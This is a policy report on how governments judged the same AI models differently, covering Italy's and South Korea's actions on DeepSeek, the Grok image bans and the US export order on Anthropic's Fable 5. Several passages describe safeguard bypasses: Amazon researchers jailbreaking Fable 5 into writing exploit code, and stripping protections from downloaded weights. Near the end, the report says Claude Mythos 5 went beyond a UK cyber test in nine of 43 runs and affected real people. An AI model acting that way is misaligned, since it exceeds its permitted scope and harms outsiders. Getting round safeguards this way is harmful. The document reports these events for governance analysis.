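# Divergent national verdicts on the same general-purpose AI model and the incentives they give developers

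## What counts as a national verdict on an AI model, and who can give one?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. Developers usually release such a model in many countries at about the same time, but no world regulator judges it. Each government reaches its own conclusions under its own laws, so one country may block a chatbot that its neighbour does not restrict.

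A national verdict is an official conclusion about a model, or about a service that runs on it. It can be binding, such as a ban, a fine or a clearance, or only advisory, such as a published evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The European Union issues both kinds on behalf of its member states and counts here as another jurisdiction. Differences between verdicts matter partly because developers could gain by seeking out the most lenient authority.

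### The layers of a deployed model

Alibaba, a Chinese company, offers its Qwen family of models through its own chatbot and cloud service, and lets anyone download many of them. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb each day with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and one of the models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them.

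A regulator with concerns about Qwen could therefore be looking at the weights, the developer's own service, or the products that other companies build on the model, often under their own names. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The developer's service may be an app, a website, or an API, which is an interface through which other software sends requests to the developer's servers. Freshfields, a law firm, lists the routes to market that the European Commission recognises, which span all three: a software package, an API, a public repository, a physical copy, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own machines, a web chatbot and a mobile app. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some models that a company uses only internally as placed on the market, if the process that uses them is essential to a product or service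 for others.

EU law gives the companies at these layers different names. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a provider develops a model and distributes it under its own brand, a downstream provider integrates someone else's model into its own system, and a deployer uses an AI system in its operations. A company that only puts an interface on an unmodified model does not count as a downstream provider.

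A ban on an app does not affect model weights that companies have already downloaded. If a regulator ordered Alibaba's chatbot out of the app stores, Airbnb's assistant would keep working, because Alibaba no longer controls anything it depends on. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's select committee on China, pointed out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees compared this with the Chinese telecoms equipment that American carriers later had to remove, and judged the models harder to trace. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and inventory among the uses that the committees found at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. DoorDash had deployed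 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model that was embedded in a larger system could take six months.

An order to add safeguards has the same limit. The developer can install a filter in its app, but someone who holds the weights can remove the model's protections. For the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the committees put the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of computing. Closed models are easier to restrict because their weights stay on the developer's servers, so one order to the developer can cut off the app and every local product that relies on the API.

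### The kinds of verdict

Governments use at least six kinds of verdict, and they come from different offices.

| Verdict | Who usually issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Market ban | Data protection authority, communications regulator, ministry or court | The developer, and sometimes app stores or internet providers |
| Fine | Data protection, consumer or AI regulator | The company that broke the rule |
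| Order to change the product | Usually the same regulators | The developer or deployer |
| Ban on government devices | Cybersecurity agency or the ministry in charge of government IT | Public bodies and their staff |
| Export restriction | Trade or commerce ministry | Suppliers under that country's jurisdiction |
| Advisory evaluation | AI safety institute | Nobody |

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, usually without the power to block them. The US institute is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

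The rows of the table are easy to confuse in news reports. Several governments barred officials from using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on work devices, but the public in those countries could still use it. Purchasing rules are similarly limited to government. A US order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only models that the government deems ideologically neutral, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), but private buyers may ignore it.

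A country can restrict exports to a foreign AI developer or exports of its own developers' models. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American firms may supply to it but does not stop them from downloading its models. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a limit would keep a model out of foreign markets even if no foreign regulator had objected to it.

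Some official acts fall just short of a verdict. In August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to its list of digital services that face closer scrutiny under its online content rules. The listing brings extra duties, but it is not a finding that OpenAI broke a rule. In the United States, a June 2026 order invites developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days early but does not require it, and an accord that company heads signed in September carries no penalties, as eNCA reported. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes a patchwork of state laws instead of a national AI law in the United States, a set of regulations under the Cyberspace Administration in China, and a mix of voluntary frameworks and sector rules in Singapore. The same complaint about the same model could therefore go to an agency with power to punish in one country and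 have no obvious recipient in another.

### Who can require a test, and who can act on the result

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on these powers outside the United States and China. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that matters as a market or rule-maker but hosts no developer at the frontier of model capability. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions: France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East.

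Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched statute books, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. They recorded each document's legal force separately from the wording of its provisions, and logged an absence where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of them (22 percent) are legally binding. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

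Evaluation shows the widest gap between how much jurisdictions have written and how much of it is binding. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on it, but only six are binding law. Just two of those six, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI, oblige the company that built the model. (Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, which conflicts with their own count of the Korean article.) Ninety of the provisions provide for self-assessment. Most name a type of test without stating what result would count as a failure.

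Governments that don't require developers to test their models have taken different approaches. The UK, Japan and Canada evaluate models themselves, and developers take part by agreement. Singapore and India publish test methods and leave others to apply them. Australia and the Emirates rely on bodies that already had power over certain companies, such as a purchasing department over its suppliers or a central bank over the firms it licenses. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would make evaluation mandatory, but none has passed.

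Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have an evaluation body: the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK. Only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. It can fine a developer, require it to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. UK AISI is among the most active testers in the sample, but it has no statutory mandate and cannot compel a developer to change a model. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the gap outside the EU is "in authority rather than in capability".

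The evidence for that conclusion is stronger on authority than on capability. The researchers coded each body's formal powers but did not check whether it has the staff, money or skill to test a frontier model. An institute described in a strategy document counts towards capability even if it has never tested anything.

The survey's method also misses some forms of authority. It excludes national security measures, which are often the basis for bans on government devices. It also excludes general laws that mention neither generative AI nor a harm specific to it, though such a law may be all a data protection authority needs to block a chatbot. A measure's legal form can also be misleading. A Japanese interviewee told the researchers that companies read a ministry's guidance as "obey", and an Emirati bank that ignores its central bank's guidance risks its licence. The survey is therefore good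 evidence that few governments can compel a test of the model itself, but much weaker evidence about who can take an app off the market.

It can also be unclear whether a rule covers a model or a system, which in the EU's sense is a working product built on a model. Of the 52 legal definitions that the researchers collected, half describe a model and only four describe a system in that sense. The EU alone separates the two in binding law. Elsewhere, a developer may be unable to tell whether a rule applies to the training of its model or only to the products that others make from it.

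### Choosing between authorities

Because authorities have uneven powers, a developer has a reason to care which one judges it. Forum shopping means choosing an authority because you expect it to decide in your favour. The term comes from litigation, where a plaintiff may be able to choose among several courts. An AI company could do something similar by choosing where to put its European headquarters. Regulators may respond with a race to the bottom, in which they lower their standards in turn to attract or keep companies. Forum shopping does not necessarily cause such a race, since an authority may be popular with companies without changing how it decides.

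Mutual recognition and harmonisation both aim to reduce duplicated work. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's approval or test results instead of repeating the work, as EU countries do with many medicines. That makes the original decision more important, because a careless approval in one country can open the market in others. Under harmonisation, several jurisdictions use the same rules or test methods, though officials may still interpret a common rule differently or enforce it more vigorously in some places than in others.

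The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has a one-stop shop. The national authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the supervision of that company's cross-border data processing. A company with its European headquarters in Dublin therefore deals mainly with the Irish authority, even over users in Spain or Poland.

### When two verdicts really conflict

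Two national verdicts diverge only when the authorities examined the same version of a model, asked the same question about it, had comparable evidence and still reached opposite conclusions. Many apparent conflicts between governments do not meet these conditions.

It can be hard to tell which version of a model a verdict covers. A developer can update a model without changing its name, and the developer's app may contain filters that a downloaded copy lacks. On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, about a week before the Chinese company Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. UK AISI planned further tests once the weights were out. If the later results had differed from the earlier ones, the reason might have been a change in the system being tested.

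Most comparisons between national verdicts fail because the evaluators asked different questions. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models in aggregate capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI also published results for that model, but it tested only cyberattack skills, using short tasks at four difficulty levels and longer attacks on simulated networks. A different gap in the British results would not contradict the American figure, because a model can lag overall and still be close to the leading models in one skill.

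A single government department can appear to disagree with itself. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, which includes the Chinese company Zhipu. CAISI, which is part of the same department, rated a Zhipu model as probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The two decisions don't conflict, because the listing restricts trade with the company, while the assessment measures its product.

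Authorities work from different evidence when one can demand internal documents and another has only the public app. Joint testing removes much of that difference. In the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI reported that the model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. That put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2. Washington and London now have the same score, so if they go on to treat the model differently, the cause will be something other than that result. Authorities can also choose different remedies without reaching opposite conclusions. If one fines a company for a breach and another orders it to correct the same breach, they agree about what the company did.

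Two regulators who apply different laws may both be right. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though the developer may try to rebut the presumption. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds two further conditions, on how advanced the model is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold but at half the Korean one, so the EU can presume systemic risk while South Korea leaves the model outside its own class. Regulators within one country can also differ without error. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that a single AI decision can violate several regulations at once, and a privacy regulator may find a breach where a consumer regulator finds none. The developer still faces heavier duties in one market than in the other, so a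 difference in law alone can affect where it launches.

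## Where have governments judged the same model differently, and how did its developer respond?

Since the start of 2025, governments have reacted very differently to the same AI service at least three times: DeepSeek's chatbot, the image tool in xAI's Grok, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Few of these differences count as true divergences once we compare the version each government judged, the question it asked and the evidence it used.

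### DeepSeek in Europe and South Korea

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its free app reached the top of the American iOS store. According to the app's privacy policy, the company stored users' data in China. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) gives the fullest account of how governments reacted, covering events up to 29 January 2026.

Italy was the first Western country to act. On 28 January 2025 its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, on what legal basis, whether it stored them in China, and whether it scraped personal data from the web to train its models. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone, but that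 the website still worked in Italy and people who had already registered could still use the service. On 30 January it prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It objected that the privacy policy was only in English and did not state the legal basis for each use of data, and that storing data in China breached the GDPR's security rules.

The ban was still in force a year later. By April 2026, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company had newer models. The Garante's order concerns the processing of personal data, so putting a new model behind the same chatbot would not by itself end the ban. The order also does not cover downloaded weights.

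DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply and every national authority could act alone. By mid-February 2025, at least seven besides the Garante had questioned the company, begun an analysis or opened an investigation. Ireland's authority wrote to DeepSeek the day before the Italian ban, but a year later Christakis and Raj found no public follow-up. Authorities in Luxembourg, Poland, the Netherlands and Lithuania warned the public directly, which is unusual for a data protection authority. Luxembourg's advised people never to enter personal or confidential data in the online version. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, expanded its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general. Christakis and Raj record no European authority clearing DeepSeek and only the Garante banning it.

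Greece got the fastest result. On 21 May 2025 its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, as Article 27 of the GDPR requires of foreign companies that serve Europeans. DeepSeek appointed Prighter, a Viennese firm, a week later, and the Greek authority closed that part of its case the next day.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) had less success when it asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June the commissioner notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Such a notice obliges a platform to review the content but not to remove it, and both companies left the app in their German stores.

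Berlin relied on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards when personal data go to a country whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. Christakis thinks the office chose the wrong article. He argues that, under the Board's guidelines, the transfer rules do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its European users. The GDPR's rules on security and transparency, which the Garante had relied on, would still apply to DeepSeek. Both authorities found that DeepSeek was breaking the GDPR, but they disagreed about which of its rules.

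Many governments also barred DeepSeek from official devices. The US Navy did so on 24 January 2025, before any data protection authority had acted. The Pentagon blocked the service on its network four days later, after employees had been using it for about two days. NASA, the House of Representatives and several American states followed, as did Australia, Taiwan, Japan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic. The British cybersecurity agency left the choice to the public but warned that anything users typed would go to China. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI apps, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices, while the country's IT minister suggested that DeepSeek's model could run on Indian servers after security checks. Few of the bans separated the model from the app so clearly, but the University of Idaho, applying US Department of Energy requirements,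 banned even downloaded DeepSeek models from devices that the department owned.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), much like the Garante, began by questioning DeepSeek, which had launched in the country on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy only in Chinese and English. The commission sent its questions by email at the end of that month because DeepSeek had no local representative. DeepSeek conceded that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it removed the app from Korean app stores at the commission's recommendation, though existing users could keep using it.

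The commission then inspected the service. It found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, including the full text of prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. The terms excluded children under 14, but the sign-up process did not check users' ages. DeepSeek added an age check and repaired several security flaws during the inspection. The commission published its findings on 24 April with a list of corrections, including deleting the data already sent abroad. DeepSeek accepted them, and the app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension began. The corrections have the force of binding orders, and the commission said it would inspect at least twice a year.

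| Issue | South Korea | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether local law applies | DeepSeek conceded it around the end of January 2025 | DeepSeek denied it on 29 January 2025 |
| Privacy terms for local users | 28 March 2025 | 14 February 2025 |
| Local representative | Late February 2025 | 28 May 2025 |
| Opt-out from training on prompts | 17 March 2025 | No specific opt-out in the policy of 22 December 2025 |
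| Data sent to China | New transfers of prompts to Volcano Engine stopped on 10 April 2025 | Berlin still found the transfers unlawful on 27 June 2025 |

DeepSeek published privacy terms for Europeans two weeks after the Italian ban, and six weeks before it gave the PIPC a Korean version. Those terms set out a legal basis for each use of data, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the GDPR did not apply. But Korea got more from DeepSeek, and sooner, on the representative, the training opt-out and the flow of data to China.

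Christakis and Raj give three explanations. The first is the PIPC's reputation for severity, since it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case about the payment service Kakao Pay. The second is a Korean rule that a foreign company with a local business unit must make that unit its representative, while the GDPR lets companies hire a third party. Third, they suggest that South Korea was worth more to DeepSeek than any single European country.

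The rule on representatives is the weakest explanation, because Korea tightened it in April 2025, after DeepSeek had named its Korean representative in February. The commercial explanation may be right, but the study gives no figures for DeepSeek's Korean users or revenue to support it. The PIPC's reputation is a better explanation, though the Garante also had one, having banned ChatGPT in 2023 and later fined OpenAI €15 million.

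Christakis and Raj's alternative explanation is that DeepSeek was simply overwhelmed. It was less than two years old, reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, and suddenly faced questions from a dozen jurisdictions. That would explain a careless reply to the Garante within a day. It explains the opt-out less well, because DeepSeek had built one for Korea by March and still did not clearly offer it to Europeans in December. Christakis and Raj think the truth lies somewhere between a small company setting priorities and what they call cynical forum shopping. But this was not forum shopping in the usual sense, because DeepSeek could choose which regulators to satisfy but not which ones judged it.

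The authorities had also asked for different things, which may matter as much as any explanation in the study. The PIPC wanted disclosure, a legal basis for sending data abroad, the deletion of some data and better controls, all of which DeepSeek could provide without moving its servers. Berlin wanted evidence that data in China was protected to a standard equivalent to the EU's, and it objected partly because Chinese authorities have wide powers to obtain data from Chinese companies. DeepSeek could not change those powers. It could have kept Germans' data out of China or left the German stores, but either would have been far more burdensome than revising a privacy policy. The Greek order required only a name and address, and DeepSeek obeyed it within a week.

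Christakis and Raj also conclude that this regulation slowed DeepSeek down in the West and nowhere else. They cite January 2026 estimates by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute that put DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba, 43 percent in Russia, 18 percent in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe. Its share was low across North America and Europe. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release, according to CAISI.

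Neither figure is strong evidence of the bans' effect. The downloads are of weights, which Italy's order did not cover. The market shares follow the availability of American rivals at least as closely as they follow regulation. American services face restrictions in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, and Microsoft found the app preloaded on Chinese phones in several regions. Some Europeans may have ignored DeepSeek because they already had ChatGPT. Comparing Italy with Spain or France, where DeepSeek faced questions but no ban, would be a better test.

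The findings of Italy's Garante and South Korea's PIPC do not meet the conditions for a true divergence. Both regulators found, on similar facts, that DeepSeek had broken privacy law, although the PIPC relied on months of inspection and the Garante on a one-day exchange of letters. Their remedies differed, and so did the company's response. Regulators came closest to opposite conclusions later, when South Korea allowed the app back in April 2025 and Berlin's data protection authority declared it unlawful in June. By then DeepSeek had changed the service in South Korea, and the two authorities were applying different laws.

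### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. From late December 2025, X users used Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases minors, to show them in bikinis or underwear. The tool was the same in every country and anyone could see the results, so governments had much the same evidence.

*Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) reports that Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X on 3 January 2026 and to xAI on 8 January. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the block would protect women, children and the wider community from fake pornography. Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January, after its regulator judged the companies' replies "insufficient to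 prevent harm or ensure legal compliance". Both countries have strict laws against online pornography. When *Fortune* asked xAI about the two blocks, the company replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

Other governments moved more slowly. *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement* (Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter, 2026) reports that, as of 16 January, the UK and the EU had taken gradual steps that could lead to long investigations, while authorities in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Australia were still weighing their options. It attributes the varied responses to differences in national law and, in many cases, to domestic politics.

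X announced its main changes on 14 January, and news reports disagreed about how far they went. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that the limit on editing photographs applies only where such images are against the law. X's statement, which DW quoted at length, contained two rules. Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. It would also stop generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only for users "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". DeepLearning.AI interprets the statement the same way in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X also restricted all image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, as Channels TV reported in *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

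So X changed one feature worldwide and another country by country. The changes did not fully work at first. The Washington Times (2026) found on the afternoon of 15 January that free users could still alter a picture by clicking on it and choosing the edit button.

Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February, three weeks after blocking it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X had sent the minister a letter promising to comply with Indonesian law. The letter listed stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents, according to Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. None of these is clearly specific to Indonesia. X told the ministry that it had already taken several steps, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to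 Comply with Indonesian Law*, so the letter may largely have restated what X had announced to everyone in January. The ministry called the return conditional and said it would check the promises and could block Grok again. *Indonesia lifts Grok ban conditionally*, from the small news site The Biggish, reports that Malaysia's block and a similar ban in the Philippines ended on 23 January.

It is difficult to say who caused X to change the product, because the blocks were short and the investigations elsewhere were only beginning at the time. X announced the change three days after Malaysia's block, but EU and UK authorities were also looking into the matter, and X has more to lose from a European fine than from three weeks without Grok in Indonesia. The European Commission had taken note of the new measures by 15 January. The limit to paying users, however, came before both blocks, one day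 after one of Malaysia's notices and six days after the other.

These verdicts do not truly diverge either, because an open investigation does not contradict a ban. Indonesia and Malaysia reached a conclusion within days, while Britain and the EU had reached none by mid-January. Nobody in this episode had examined the model itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026), a database entry, classifies Indonesia's decision as content moderation, the branch of law covering what platforms publish.

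National laws differ on whether a fabricated picture of a real adult in underwear is illegal. X blocked the feature for making such pictures only in countries that prohibit them, so users elsewhere kept it.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, who used it to find flaws in their own systems.

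On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to both models, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the order gave no details of the security concern behind it.

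The order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice from the department telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied that regulation to foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians and Germans, which the firm says had never happened before.

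The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the older view is better, because someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so the company has released no technology. The government could reply that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by training their own models on large numbers of its answers. The essay finds that reply weak, since the same regulations exempt compiled software even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

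The apparent trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had run the same tasks on weaker models and that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's older and smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's letter contained no technical finding to weigh against it.

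Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists two explanations for the order that were circulating besides the Amazon report. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. The other was that the order continued Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its products. If either was the real reason, the order was not a verdict on the model's safety.

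Access came back in stages. In a second letter, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed approved organisations and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He credited "significant progress" in talks with the company, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day. The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

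In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It reported that the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old safeguards did. It applies to every Fable 5 user, so a programmer in Brazil now gets more refusals because of a US government concern. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for government testing, and prompt notice of serious bypasses. It made no comparable promises to other governments in that announcement.

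None of those governments had reached an opposite verdict on Fable 5, and most had not reached one. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before launch, and Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The institute's published results, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, cover an earlier model from April, which it judged better at cyberattacks than previous models. They contain no ruling on who should be allowed to use that model or its successors.

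Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the US export-control order cancelled the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commission's first public response concerned unequal treatment of European users, not the model's safety, as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported. The Commission then took its case to the White House, because Anthropic could no longer decide the matter. The EU's cybersecurity agency had also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quoted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as concluding that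 it is "never a good idea to have one option".

The closest case to a true divergence was inside the US government. The Commerce Department restricted the model while its old safeguards were in place. By Anthropic's account, CAISI, which is part of the department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two bodies therefore judged the same version, but not quite the same question, since safeguards can be very strong and still have one gap that a minister considers unacceptable. CAISI's opinion is also known here only through Anthropic, which benefits from it.

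Fable 5 is a closed model, so a single order from Anthropic's home government decided the outcome for users in every country, whereas developers are usually pictured as facing many national regulators. No foreign authority could have overruled the order by finding the model safe. Froman expects some countries to turn to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, to avoid being subject to such orders.

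Earlier British testing had led Anthropic to change its defences before launch, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes. But ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the British institute access for testing beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations. Anthropic had an obvious reason to keep a sensitive model at home, because it had just lost its main products for 18 days over foreign access. Although the decision looks like a developer choosing its evaluator, Anthropic had little to escape by avoiding the British institute, which cannot block a release.

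### What the developers stood to gain

None of the three companies picked the authority that ruled on its service. DeepSeek had the best chance to, and a company determined to find a lenient European regulator would have taken it by opening a European headquarters in a member state of its choice. That country's authority would then have taken the lead, leaving the Garante and the Berlin office much less freedom to act alone. DeepSeek instead hired a representative in Vienna, which meets the Article 27 duty but does not bring a company into the one-stop shop.

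The companies decided how widely to apply each fix. Anthropic applied its new classifier to all users. X disabled Grok's photo editing worldwide but kept the generation of new images wherever the law allowed it, and DeepSeek offered Koreans an opt-out that its European terms lacked. A company that wants to train on its users' prompts or keep a popular image feature benefits from leaving its product unchanged in each country that does not force a change, and it can do this without moving its headquarters.

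There is no sign of a race to the bottom in these cases. South Korea and Indonesia let services return after the developers made changes or promises, and the United States lifted its controls after Anthropic did both. Indonesia required the least. Its ministry accepted a letter and said it would check later, whereas South Korea's PIPC inspected DeepSeek's fixes before the app returned. That may reflect the ministry's limited resources more than a wish to please X, and nothing suggests that other governments lowered their demands in response.

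These disputes became public because a government acted against a service people were already using. They therefore don't include cases where a developer quietly skips a strict country or shows its model only to an evaluator it trusts, since those choices produce no ban or official record. The public learned through a newspaper, for example, of the decision to leave the British institute out of the Mythos 5.1 tests.

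## Why do evaluators reach different findings about the same model?

Two evaluators can reach different findings about the same model for four reasons. They may have tested different versions of it, or tested it with different safeguards or tools. They may have used different methods. One may have had access that the other lacked. Or they may have found the same thing but set different thresholds for unacceptable risk. Only the last is a disagreement about values. Evaluators can settle the other three, at least in principle, by comparing their methods and evidence.

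### What each evaluator had in front of it

When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models in July 2026, they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most each model could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the American models' scores indicate what an attacker could do after getting past them. A consumer regulator testing the public versions would see more refusals and could report much lower scores, and neither finding would be wrong.

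CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models. This finding is more useful to a regulator assessing Zhipu's hosted service than to one worried about downloaded copies, because people who download the model can get around its safeguards anyway.

The tools that evaluators allow can matter just as much. In a British cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI allowed internet access, as was then its standard practice, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default. An institute that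 tested the model on a sealed network, where it could not have reached anyone outside, might have reported nothing unusual.

Access also limits what evaluators can find. The British and American institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber skill from one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with 41 tasks, so this estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, UK AISI had a pre-release version with the safeguards off, which an authority with access only to the public product could not have examined. But such access depends on the developer. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes the release of Mythos 5.1 as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the British testers. Money is another limit. Axios' *The people testing AI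 for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of development are straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models.

### How test settings move a score

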